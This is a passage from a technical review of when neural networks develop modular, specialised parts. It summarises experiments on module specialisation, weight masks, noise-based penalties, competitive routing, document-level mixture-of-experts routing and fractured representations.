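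Dividing the network by its outputs helps only partly. Jarvis and colleagues gave the feature outputs and the unique outputs separate hidden layers, each connected to all the inputs. Learning one kind of output then no longer affected the other, but the module for feature outputs still used the identity label in the same proportion as before. A network became systematic only when one module received just the features and produced just the feature outputs, while the other module handled everything else. If the feature module also produced even one set of unique outputs, it behaved like an undivided network.

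Separate modules therefore aren't enough for specialisation. The data must contain a part that is simpler than the whole, and each module must receive only the inputs and outputs of its own part. To arrange this, an engineer must already know how the task divides. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to recognise the colour red. If many of its training images contain a Ferrari logo, it will partly learn to recognise the logo.

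They tested these ideas on images of three handwritten digits side by side, which form a number from 0 to 999. A nonlinear network had to name each digit and classify the whole number as one of 1,000 categories. In an undivided network, the digit error did not finish falling until the whole-number error was low. When the two kinds of output had separate layers, the network named digits almost perfectly, even in new images. Dividing the outputs worked better here than in the linear theory, probably because an image has no separate identity label for the digit module to use.

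### Learning speed and shared neurons

Learning speed can also favour shared neurons over separate ones. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks to report the properties of an object in one of three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context, and others mattered in only one. No neuron in the trained networks was specific to one context.

Instead, some neurons were active in all three contexts and learned what the examples had in common. The rest formed three groups, each active in two contexts. Every group affected all the outputs, and the groups cancelled one another's errors. With four or five contexts, neurons were shared across more contexts, because each of these groups was active in all but one.

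The learning equation suggests that this happens because neurons active in more contexts receive more of the data, so the correlations they can learn are stronger and they learn faster. *Make Haste Slowly* reports a proof, partly based on simulation, that the observed arrangement reduces the error faster than any other arrangement such a network can implement on this task. Adding a second hidden layer did not produce context-specific neurons either. All neurons in the first layer were active for every example, and groups similar to the earlier ones formed in the second layer.

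This doesn't contradict the energy argument. These networks had no penalty on activity or weights, so nothing pushed them towards the lowest-energy solution after they had learned the task. The contexts are also not range independent, because two of them never occur together. But the result shows that non-negative activity alone is not enough to separate the parts of a task, and that the fastest way to learn it may involve sharing neurons.

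### Depth, attention and superposition

The exact results on range and on built-in modules concern linear networks with a single hidden layer. Large language models have many layers, and a later layer can separate variables that an earlier one mixed, or the reverse. They also use attention, which lets each position in a text draw information from other positions and has no counterpart in these theories. With attention, how strongly one part of the input affects the result depends on the rest of the input, whereas a linear network's weights are the same for every input. Experiments on language models have to determine whether similar rules hold there.

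Both theories also assume a hidden layer large enough to rule out superposition. Dorrell and colleagues require more neurons than sources, and Jarvis and colleagues require enough neurons to learn every mode.

Even with enough neurons, the energy argument becomes weaker as features become rarer. Suppose two independent features each have the value 1 with probability p and are otherwise 0. Two neurons that each copy one feature use an average energy of 2p in total. A single neuron that adds the features uses 2p + 2p², because it reaches 2 when both are present. Mixing therefore uses 50% more energy at p = 0.5 but only 5% more at p = 0.05, although the features are range independent in both cases.

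## Training experiments that vary the data and the task

Most trained networks are too complicated for exact theory, but researchers can train small ones on tasks with known sub-tasks, change one property at a time, and see whether the network develops parts that match the sub-tasks. The earliest of these experiments already produced conflicting results.

### The first "what and where" simulations

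The brain's separate pathways for recognising and locating objects also inspired the earliest of these experiments. In *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?* (1989), Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn used small networks to test whether this division makes the two jobs easier. Each network's input was a 5 × 5 grid containing one of nine patterns in one of nine positions. Nine outputs indicated the pattern and nine others the position.

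In some networks, every hidden neuron fed all 18 outputs. In others, some hidden neurons fed only the "what" outputs and the rest fed only the "where" outputs. The split networks formed more efficient internal representations, but only if both groups had enough neurons.

The researchers had built this split in by hand, but Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, used simulated evolution to set it. Each of 200 networks inherited how many of its hidden neurons served "what", "where" or both, then learned its weights by gradient descent. The networks that learned best were the most likely to reproduce. With 18 hidden neurons and training on squared error, evolution soon removed nearly all the shared neurons. When Bullinaria switched to cross-entropy, another standard measure of error, evolution produced completely non-modular networks, which learned better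 than the modular ones.

The data and the task were the same both times. One possible reason for the difference is the size of the correction each error measure gives for a confident mistake. If a sigmoid output neuron gives y when the target is t, cross-entropy corrects its input in proportion to y − t, and squared error in proportion to (y − t)y(1 − y). For an output of 0.99 that should be 0, the extra factor y(1 − y) is about 0.01, so the correction under squared error is very small. Such weak corrections may make interference between two tasks harder to undo.

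With 36 hidden neurons, cross-entropy still led to non-modular networks, but with squared error, modules now evolved only in some runs, and a different random seed could be enough to change the outcome. *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria's later review of such simulations, adds that gradient descent by itself tends to spread both tasks over the whole hidden layer. Language models also train on cross-entropy, so the non-modular result may be the more relevant one for them, although making two nine-way choices is very different from modeling language.

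### Two modules that need to exchange one bit

Béna and Goodman built modules into their networks from the start and asked when each would specialise. Their basic network has two modules of 25 neurons, and each module receives its own handwritten digit. Within a module, every neuron connects to every other, and the network runs for a few time steps. Béna and Goodman varied how many of the possible connections between the modules were present.

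The network has to report one of the two digits if their parities match (both odd or both even) and the other if they differ. For example, if the rule is to report the first digit when the parities match and the second when they differ, the answer for 3 and 8 is 8. The module that receives the 8 can recognise it from its own input, and needs only one bit from the other module to indicate that the other digit is odd. The network can also solve the task by sending much more information between the modules, so the task allows specialised modules but doesn't require them.

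Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- In probing, they froze the trained network and trained a separate small network to name one of the digits from one module's activity. A specialised module gives away its own digit but not the other one.
- For ablation, they trained a readout to name both digits from the activity of both modules, then silenced one module and checked which digit suffered.
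- To measure correlation, they held one digit fixed, varied the other, and compared the module's activity each time. A specialised module's activity stays similar as long as its own digit is the same.

They then rescaled each result so that 0 means no link between a module and a digit and 1 means a perfect link. Chance accuracy is 10% with ten possible digits, so probing accuracies of 91% and 37% become 0.9 and 0.3. The module's specialisation is the difference between its values for the two digits, here 0.6. If the other module has the reverse pattern, its specialisation is −0.6, and the network's score is half the difference between the two, which is 0.6. The network scores 0 if both digits can be decoded equally well from both modules, or if both modules specialise equally in the same digit.

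With a tenth of the possible links between modules, the formula in the first section gives a Q of about 0.41, and the modules were still only weakly specialised. About 62 connections run in each direction, although the message they carry needs only one bit. With a single connection each way, Q rises only to 0.498, but specialisation is far stronger. The extra links also raised the network's accuracy, so training favoured using them.

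An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used modules of 100 neurons. On two of its three measures, specialisation began to rise only above a Q of 0.49. It also showed a weakness of probing. A probe trained on a module's full activity could identify the digits very well even when the module's recurrent weights were random, because the activity still contained most of the original image. The researchers therefore put a bottleneck of five neurons between each module and its output and probed that instead, since five neurons can carry a digit's identity but little of the image.

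### Correlated digits and scarce resources

In the most direct test of separable structure, Béna and Goodman made the two digits more likely to be equal. Specialisation fell as the correlation between the digits grew, and a high correlation prevented it. If one digit usually predicts the other, specialising in its own digit gives a module little advantage.

Some of this fall could come from the measure. When a probe is tested on pairs that are usually equal, it can often predict the second digit from information about the first, regardless of what the module does. Correlation also doesn't always mix functions, since the networks of Dorrell and colleagues separated even strongly correlated variables when they were range independent. However, those networks were penalised for their activity and weights, and had to get rare combinations right.

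Specialisation increased when letters replaced the digits and each module's letters came from a different set. With this change, learning to read one module's letters no longer helped much with reading the other's, and a module would have needed more capacity to do both jobs.

Specialisation also rose as neurons or links between modules became scarce, but their relative importance depended on the inputs. When each module received only its own digit, the number of links mattered most, because a module could get information about the other digit only through them. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on module size, appearing once a module was too small to recognise both digits. The weaker specialisation with shared inputs resembles the theory of Jarvis and colleagues, in which a module specialised only if it received no inputs from outside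 its own part of the task.

The output design also affected specialisation. In the basic design, each module gives its own answer and the network uses the more confident one. Often one module ended up making most of the decisions, which required it to know both digits, while the other supplied it with context. Béna and Goodman point out that this is also a division of labour, although their measures count it as low specialisation. A single readout shared by both modules led to higher specialisation, even without extreme scarcity, and so did a bottleneck before the output.

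I expect these effects to matter outside the laboratory too, but they are easy to confuse there. A large network trained on photographs, for instance, receives everything through the same inputs, the photographs' contents are correlated, and the network has plenty of neurons. All three conditions worked against specialisation in these experiments.

The form of the input also affects whether modules emerge. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, trained networks on complex behaviour, such as following a rule that depends on context. Groups of specialised neurons emerged without any constraint on the wiring, but only when the input varied along few directions (was low-dimensional). For example, the four combinations of two yes-or-no variables can lie at the corners of a flat square, or each combination can have its own direction. In the second case, a network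 can read any rule directly from its input, which may be why it needs no modules.

Simple, separate inputs do not always make a network modular. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, a recurrent network had to remember two bits, each with its own "on" and "off" inputs. Most neurons responded to both bits unless training also penalized the information shared between two groups of neurons.

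### Specialisation over time

Béna and Goodman also measured specialisation at every time step, in networks with separate inputs and a shared readout. When the images stayed the same, specialisation dropped as soon as well-connected modules began to communicate, then stayed level. With fresh noise added to the images at each step, specialisation kept falling, probably because each step brought new information worth passing on.

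In a further experiment, each digit appeared out of pure noise at a random moment. When the first digit appeared, both its own module and the other module specialised on it, because the other module's digit was still noise. When the second digit appeared, each module specialised on its own digit before specialisation declined again. These shifts were faster in networks with 100 links between the modules than in networks with one. A researcher could therefore classify the same module as specialised on its own digit, on the other digit or on neither, depending on when they measured it.

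### Finding functions with weight masks

Béna and Goodman set the boundary between the modules in advance, so their measures would miss a specialised group of neurons that crosses it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber looked for functional parts in ordinary networks with no built-in boundaries.

They first trained a network on the whole task and froze its weights. Then they gave every weight an on-off switch and trained only the switches, on one sub-task. Each switch starts with a 0.9 probability of being on. Training adjusts these probabilities to keep the sub-task's error low, while a penalty pushes every switch towards off. The weights whose switches are still on at the end form the mask for that sub-task. The switches have to be fully on or off because a mask that could rescale weights might create a function that the network had never learned.

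A mask can be tested by keeping only the weights it selects or by removing them. If the mask isolates addition, the selected weights alone should be able to add but not multiply. If the network uses these weights only for addition, removing them should leave it able to multiply but not add. Csordás and colleagues masked weights rather than neurons because two functions can pass through the same neuron but use different connections.

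Masks have a weakness similar to that of probes, because training a mask is a search that can find working parts even in a network with random weights. Béna and Goodman, who used masks as a measure in 2021, checked for this and found that their masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones.

### Separate functions and duplicate functions

In Csordás and colleagues' first task, a network added or multiplied two numbers and kept the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between, so the network had partly separated the two functions. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

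The separation was cleaner in a feedforward network, in which activity passes only from input to output. With only the addition weights left, this network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that it had separated the two operations less.

The second task required the network to add two pairs of numbers, computing a + b and c + d with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A single adder could have computed both sums. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, because otherwise it could not have used the same weights for both. The LSTM received both pairs together and had several time steps to process them.

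| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

This is a clear double dissociation, but between two copies of the same function, because the networks had learned addition twice. The result was the same when the LSTM received the pairs one after the other. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are.

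This result only partly supports the hypothesis that a network's structure matches the structure of its environment. The network separated the two separable sums, but both sums follow the same rule, and no single part of the network corresponded to that rule. Someone who had worked out how the network computes a + b would have to work out separately how it computes c + d.

The same thing happened when a network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. Only the first layer had to change, because it could undo the scrambling and pass the result to the existing later layers. Csordás and colleagues retrained the first layer each time and protected the later weights that earlier tasks used. The network still used few of the old weights until it ran out of free ones. It reused many more in its later layers when the researchers set the switches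 to favour old weights from the start, so reuse was possible, but the network did not learn it without this help.

### Weights for particular combinations

Csordás and colleagues then used SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into a series of moves. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on a restricted set. One such set included "jump" only by itself, along with other verbs in combinations. The full networks had handled combinations with "jump" well, but the masked networks did much worse on them. If the networks had applied one general rule for "twice", the masks should have left that rule intact. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the "jump" move.

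They found similar drops on a collection of mathematics problems when they trained masks on easy problems and tested them on hard ones of the same type. In both cases the networks seem to have relied partly on weights for particular combinations. This is weaker evidence than the double-addition result, because the penalty removes every weight that the restricted set doesn't need, which might include some that a general rule uses only for harder cases.

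Image classifiers also had weights specific to a single class. Removing the aeroplane weights made a network mistake aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds, but hardly changed its accuracy on the other classes.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks fail to reuse functions because routing is difficult. To use one adder for two pairs of numbers, a network must bring both pairs to the same place in the same format, then send each answer to the right output. In a standard network, the weights that move information also transform it, and training seldom finds weights that deliver both pairs in the same format.

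### Later searches for reusable parts

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick objected in *Break It Down* (2023) that Csordás and colleagues had never looked for the intermediate steps of a task, such as a general "repeat" operation in SCAN. Lepori and colleagues trained networks to find the odd one out among four images. In one version, three of the images each showed one shape inside and touching another. A network could solve this by learning "inside" and "touching" separately, or by just learning what the correct combination looks like.

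The researchers trained a mask on "inside" alone, removed the weights it selected, and then compared tests where the odd image broke only the "inside" rule with tests where it broke only the "touching" rule. They ran similar tests on a small language model, using sentences whose subject and verb did or did not agree in number. The results were mostly in the direction one would expect if networks learn the steps separately, even though training included no penalty on weights.

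Some steps were much easier to isolate than others. In an image network that had to combine the number of shapes with whether they touched, the contact step depended on a small, separable set of weights, while the number step was spread more widely. In three cases, including the number step, the pattern did not differ significantly from that in a network with random weights. Pretraining on general text made the separation more consistent in the language model, but pretraining did not help in the image networks.

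These results answer the objection about intermediate steps, but they don't show reuse, since each network needed each step in only one place. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, came closer to showing it. They trained one network to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same two binary numbers, with separate outputs for each and a penalty that favours few connections. For each calculation, they then kept only the quarter of the weights in each layer that most affected its output. The remaining network still did well on that calculation and worse on the others.

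They then connected these parts by hand, so that the addition part computed a + b and the multiplication part multiplied the result by a. Without retraining, this chain computed a(a + b) about as accurately as the full network or better when the penalty was strong. A second arrangement, which computed a² and ab separately and then added them, also worked. The score counts individual binary digits, many of which a network can get right by guessing, so it overstates partial success.

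In this experiment, the researchers did the routing themselves, rounding each part's output to zeros and ones and feeding it back in through the ordinary inputs. The network had therefore learned reusable parts, but this doesn't show that it used its own adder to compute a(a + b). The result fits Csordás and colleagues' explanation that the functions are usable and the difficulty lies in connecting them.

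### How far small tasks can take the argument

Small experiments are useful for refuting general claims, such as that modular wiring guarantees modular function or that a shared rule guarantees a shared part of the network. They provide much less evidence about what usually happens in large networks.

Whether a modular network outperforms a non-modular one can depend on size alone. In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, Tosh describes earlier simulations in which a modular network of 25 neurons did worse than one of two non-modular designs, while a modular network of 145 neurons did better than both. But the larger networks never became modular when Tosh let their connections evolve gradually, because the populations got stuck on non-modular solutions.

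It is also unclear whether a large language model counts as rich or poor in resources. It has far more neurons than Béna and Goodman's modules, but it also has far more to learn. Their results suggest that the deciding factor is whether one part of the network could do everything by itself, which is hard to determine for a language model.

Experimenters also have to know the sub-tasks in advance. Lepori and colleagues could train a mask for "inside" only because they had built it into the task. If a network divides the task in a way nobody has thought of, a mask or probe for the expected sub-task may show only a diffuse pattern.

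Whether a network looks modular also depends on what counts as a part, as it did for the copying network. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examined recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. Some looked non-modular neuron by neuron but had clearly separate subspaces for different tasks. Weight masks could miss this kind of separation, because removing a single weight can disturb several directions of activity at once.

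## Training experiments that vary the learning process

The same separable task can produce a modular or a non-modular network, depending on how the network learns it. In simulated evolution, selecting for accuracy alone did not produce modules, but adding any one of these conditions did: changing the goals over time, penalizing connections, or using mutations that multiply connection weights. Some of these conditions have counterparts in gradient descent, and researchers have also tried penalties and routing rules with no obvious parallel in evolution.

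### Changing goals

A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a programme for AI alignment research projects, investigated when optimised systems become modular. It first tried to replicate Kashtan and Alon's retina experiment, still using simulated evolution. The networks came out non-modular whether the goal stayed fixed or kept switching between AND and OR, and changing the mutation rate, population size or selection rule didn't make them modular. The original experiment used a more elaborate selection rule, so the replication wasn't exact. But if changing goals are as general a cause of modularity as Kashtan and Alon suggested, the effect should survive such a small difference.

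The team suspected that repeatedly switching between the same two goals had favoured networks tuned to that particular switch. The retina task has at least one shortcut of this kind. If one neuron's activity equals the number of objects on the retina (0, 1 or 2), the network can solve AND by requiring a count of 2 and OR by requiring at least 1. Only a threshold has to change, and no neuron has to represent one side alone. The shortcut would fail for a goal such as "left but not right", because the count is the same whichever side a single object is on. The team therefore proposed switching each time to a combination of the same sub-goals that had not been used before.

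It also tried to define a modular change of goal, which earlier work had left to intuition. A change would count as modular if there were two networks, one good at each goal, that differed only in a single module. A reader pointed out that this definition could count every pair of goals as modular. If a tenth of a network's weights is enough for either goal, both solutions can be put in the same tenth, so the two networks differ only there.

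There is very little evidence on whether changing goals makes networks modular under gradient descent. The team planned to train image networks to read two handwritten digits and add or subtract them, but had no results when it described its first ten weeks of work. No published experiment seems to have settled the question since. The closest result still comes from the solvable model of Kashtan and colleagues, which amounts to gradient descent but has no hidden layer.

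Ordinary training probably provides little of this pressure. Engineers usually shuffle the examples, so each small batch contains a mix of different kinds and the goal hardly changes from one step to the next. This resembles very fast switching in the solvable model, which amounted to training on the average of the goals. A network with hidden neurons can do well on that average without being modular.

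### Noise that grows with activity

Noise inside the network produces modules more reliably. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output had to be a different nonlinear function of one input. The inputs varied independently, so the task was fully separable. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and every neuron could connect to every neuron in the next layer.

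During training, the researchers added random noise to each neuron's activity h, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. If α is 0, all neurons are equally noisy. If α is 1, the variance grows in proportion to the activity, as in a Poisson process, which roughly describes how real neurons fire. If α is 2, the standard deviation of the noise grows in proportion to the activity.

Networks trained without noise, or with α = 0, mixed the four inputs. With α = 1 or α = 2, the connections split into four separate groups, one for each function. More noise made the groups clearer but the network less accurate, so the noise strength had to balance the two.

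To see why the type of noise matters, consider a neuron with activity h and an outgoing weight w. Its noise reaches the next layer multiplied by w, and so adds an error proportional to w²|h|^α. Summing over all connections gives a penalty that one can add to the training objective without using any actual noise:

penalty = Σ w²|h|^α

When α is 0, the penalty is ordinary weight decay, which doesn't favour modules, as the copying network showed. When α is 2, the penalty also depends on activity, and the bias argument of Dorrell and colleagues applies. Suppose two independent sources range evenly from −1 to 1, and activity can't be negative. If each neuron encodes one source, with activities s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, the total penalty is 2.67. If each neuron mixes both sources, the neurons need larger biases to keep their activity from going negative, which raises the penalty to 4.67.

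A network can't lower the combined penalty by halving all its activity and doubling its outgoing weights, because the product of activity and weights stays the same. A penalty on activity alone also produced modules, but it permanently silenced some neurons. An active neuron with weak outgoing connections adds almost nothing to the combined penalty, so it remains available.

Qian and colleagues ran several controls, and the results fit this explanation. A linear network without biases stayed mixed even with α = 2, as expected if biases put mixing at a disadvantage. Neurons whose output levels off for large inputs gave weaker modules than ReLU-like neurons. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights produced sparse connections but no clear modules. Dropout, a common technique that randomly silences neurons during training, did produce modules. Silencing a neuron changes its output by exactly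 its activity, so dropout behaves like noise with α = 2. Some networks trained with dropout may therefore have been pushed toward modularity unintentionally.

The penalty also worked when the inputs didn't line up with the sub-tasks. In one version, the researchers rotated two of the four inputs by 45 degrees, so that two of the functions each needed a combination of both. The network combined them in its first layer and kept four separate groups after that. When the task instead required mixing two of the results, the network kept everything separate until the last layer. These results are encouraging for real data, where the useful variables are rarely on separate inputs. However, rotating two inputs is a very simple kind of entanglement.

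### The amount of data and the gain in generalisation

The number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of sub-tasks. Qian and colleagues' explanation is that a network can learn that one output doesn't depend on another's input only from examples that lie close together, and each added dimension multiplies the number of examples needed to fill the space that densely.

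Suppose each input's range is divided into five intervals, which split the input space into boxes, and each box needs about as many examples as there are inputs. Four inputs then require about 4 × 5⁴ = 2,500 examples, while eight require about 8 × 5⁸, or 3.1 million. A learner given the pairing of inputs and outputs in advance could treat the task as several one-input problems and would need only a few examples for each. The penalty helps gradient descent reach the modular solution, but the network still has to learn the task's separable structure from the data.

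Once modules had formed, the networks coped better with noise than networks trained with weight decay. The more striking gain, in generalisation, came from a different experiment in which the modules were there before training. The task was to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = exp[−2(x₁² + x₂²)]

from examples in which both inputs had the same sign. Within the unit circle, these examples cover two of the four quadrants. One network processed each input in its own module before combining the results. It was usually just as accurate in the two quadrants it had never seen, because each module had learned a quadratic function of its own input. A fully connected network did well on the training quadrants and much worse on the others. So did a network with the same narrow middle but no separation before it.

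The modular network usually generalised correctly, but in two or three runs out of 20 it found a different function that fitted the training quadrants and failed elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show that the noise penalty would bring the same benefit, since a network that needs dense data to become modular may already have seen most of the combinations on which modularity would have helped.

### Penalties on preset groups

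A more direct approach is to divide the neurons into groups before training and penalise the information the groups share. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, did this with recurrent networks of 40 neurons split into two halves, using the two-bit memory task from the previous section. A second network estimated how much information the activity of one half carried about the activity of the other, and training reduced this amount.

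All 20 networks learned the task, and on average each half followed mainly one of the bits. But the recurrent weights became clearly modular in only 10 of the runs. In a representative failure, one half handled both bits while the other lost most of its connections and carried little but noise. This satisfied the penalty without dividing the task, because a half that does nothing useful shares no information with the other.

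Activity and wiring also differed in modularity in a harder task, where the network had to separate two chaotic signals that had been added together. Tomoda and colleagues measured Q on the correlations between neurons and on the weights between them. With weight decay, Q was about 0.38 for the correlations and 0.09 for the weights. Without it, Q stayed the same for the correlations but fell to about 0.01 for the weights, so the neurons behaved as two groups even though their connections were barely divided.

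Golechha and colleagues (2025) also penalised connections directly, using a training term that concentrates weight inside preset clusters and removes it between them. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, object that this produces modular wiring but not reliably specialised modules. They report that Golechha and colleagues found the clusters no more dependably specialised than groups of neurons in ordinary networks. This agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that two halves of a network with few connections between them can still perform much the same function.

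### Competition between modules

Rossigneux and Haroun's alternative, Sparse Competitive Modules, leaves the weights alone and makes groups of neurons compete for inputs. They divide a layer into, say, four modules. For each image, the module with the strongest activity wins, and the network sets the output of the others to zero. The strengths also give each module a probability q of being chosen, and training adds the following term to the usual classification error:

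routing term = average of H(q) − H(average of q)

H is entropy, which is 0 if one module has all the probability and about 1.39 if four modules share it equally. The first part is low when the network makes a clear choice of module for each image. The second is high when the network's choices across a batch of images use all the modules.

Both parts are necessary, and neither uses the image's label. If every image goes to the same module, both entropies are 0 and the term is 0. If every image is split evenly among the modules, the term is 1.39 − 1.39, which is also 0. The term reaches its minimum of −1.39 only when each image goes to a single module and the four modules receive equal numbers of images. The second part prevents the kind of collapse that occurred in the memory networks.

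The researchers trained a small image network on 100 classes of photographs and compared it with an ordinary network and one trained under the cluster penalty. The first two rows below are averages over several runs with modules in one layer. The ablation results come from a single run of each network with groups in two layers. For the ablations, they assigned each class to the group it activated most often, removed one group at a time, and measured how much more accuracy fell on that group's classes than on the rest.

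| | Ordinary training | Cluster penalty | Competitive modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Information the chosen group gives about the class (maximum 1.39) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Extra loss on a group's own classes, earlier layer | 10.6 points | 21.9 points | 11.0 points |
| Extra loss on a group's own classes, later layer | 6.8 points | 13.9 points | 18.2 points |
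| Classes assigned to the largest group, earlier layer | 39 | 69 | 28 |

Competition lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and made the choice of module far more informative about the class. In the ablation tests, competition made a clear causal difference only in the later layer. In the earlier layer, the extra loss was hardly larger than in the ordinary network. Ordinary networks probably show such a loss because removing the neurons that respond most to a class will usually hurt that class most.

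The table also weakens part of the case against the cluster penalty. The penalty reduced accuracy no more than competition did, and it led to the largest extra loss in the earlier layer. Its main problem was that it divided the classes unevenly. One group in the earlier layer had 69 of the 100 classes, and one in the later layer had 86, so most of the network's work was still concentrated in one group per layer.

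The data did influence which classes shared a module. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, did so about three times as often as expected by chance. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained separate networks with four and eight modules. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in the four-module network, 28% also shared one in the eight-module network, compared with 14% expected by chance. The figure would have been about 48% if the eight modules had come from splitting each of the four in half, so the two groupings partly matched. As in simulated evolution with a connection cost, the experimenters supplied the pressure to form modules, and the task helped determine the boundaries between them.

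Modules learned to classify on their own only when the researchers silenced the losing modules during training. When all modules stayed active in training, the strongest module still indicated the class, but it performed poorly when the researchers removed the others at test time. It had learned to recognise its classes but still relied on the other modules to classify them.

### Experts shared by a whole document

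Some language models contain separate modules that compete for inputs. In a mixture of experts, each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). These experts need not match topics. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by the experts that processed them in a standard model and found groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A text on any subject contains all of these, so it needs nearly all the experts.

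The EMO model uses the fact that a document usually stays on one subject. Its router first scores every expert for each token in the document. It averages these scores over the document and keeps the experts with the highest averages as a pool, then chooses each token's experts from that pool. Different documents can have different pools, and the model gets no labels for a document's subject.

The model has 128 experts in each such layer, one of which is always active, and each token uses eight. The researchers drew the pool size for each document at random, from eight experts up to all of them, because a model trained with one pool size did poorly with others. They also had to change how they applied a standard rule that makes the router use all experts equally. Engineers usually apply this rule to a few documents at a time, which pushes the tokens of one document towards different experts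 and so conflicts with restricting the document to a pool. Applying the rule across many documents removed most of this conflict.

Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard model with the same design on the same trillion tokens. With all its experts, EMO scored slightly lower than the standard model on four of five groups of tests, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, and slightly higher on the fifth. EMO lost much less accuracy than the standard model when they kept only the experts most useful for a given subject, such as physics or history. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 point and the standard model about 10. With an eighth, the losses were about 3 and 15 points.

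The researchers also took a standard model and applied the document rule only in a final phase of 50 billion tokens. These are the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects on which guessing gives about 25%:

| Experts kept | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document rule throughout training | 42.8% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 39.9% | 36.1% |
| Document rule only in the final phase | 42.3% | 41.3% | 38.8% | 35.4% | 32.1% |

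Using the rule only late in training produced some modularity, but less than using it from the start. EMO's full model scores only 18 points above guessing. With eight experts it keeps about 11 of those points, while a standard model that loses 15 points keeps very little of its margin over guessing.

This is the best evidence so far, from a fairly large language model, that the learning process matters when the data stay the same. Both models trained on the same documents, which covered separate subjects, but only the document rule made small groups of experts useful on their own. EMO's experts formed groups for subjects such as health, politics and film reviews, and its later layers used clearly different experts for different subjects.

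EMO soon fell to chance accuracy when experts were chosen at random, so the selected experts do contain something specific to their subject. But each subset was tested mainly on its own subject, and a double dissociation would also require the physics experts to fail at history and the history experts to fail at physics. The separation is also only partial, because every subject uses the same attention layers and the same always-active expert. On MMLU's miscellaneous category, EMO's small subsets did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, as expected if the knowledge for such questions is spread over many groups of experts.

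### The order in which a network learns

Two networks with the same behaviour can also differ internally because they reached it by different routes. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, along with a picture of what each hidden neuron does, so one can see how the network builds its output.

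Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures, and the software mutated the networks that generated them to make the next 15. The networks started small and gained neurons and connections over time. Nobody set a target, and visitors often chose whatever looked interesting.

Kumar and colleagues converted a Picbreeder network that draws a skull into a standard layered form, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but the hidden neurons differ. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later neurons correspond to features such as the mouth and the eyes. In the trained copy, the neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides match only in the final output.

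Changing a single weight also has different effects in the two networks. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opens the mouth or closes an eye while the rest of the skull stays intact. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that have no obvious meaning. Similar differences appeared with two other Picbreeder images.

They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, here the shape of half a skull, in several unconnected ways. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. Csordás and colleagues had found fracture without much entanglement in networks that learned addition twice but kept the two copies well separated.

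Neurons can look mixed when the useful directions are only rotated, as in the copying network. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by looking at the main directions of activity in each layer and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the Picbreeder network still changed in meaningful ways, so a simple rotation is unlikely to explain the difference.

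Their preferred explanation is the order of learning. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before anything that looked like a face. If an early neuron computes a function such as x², which is the same on the left and the right, anything built only on that neuron is symmetric, so a later mutation that adds an eye adds two. Gradient descent started with the finished skull as its target and could reduce the error on each side separately. Once it has fitted both sides, computing them together would not reduce the error further.

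The two processes differed in more than order. People chose the Picbreeder images, and people like symmetry. The software also added neurons gradually, while gradient descent had the full network from the start. An older experiment by Woolley and Stanley helps to separate these factors. They used the same software to evolve networks directly toward Picbreeder images, without human users, and the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that gradual growth alone isn't enough to prevent fracture and that aiming at a fixed target contributes to it, although a larger network isn't necessarily a fractured one.

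### From one picture to a large model

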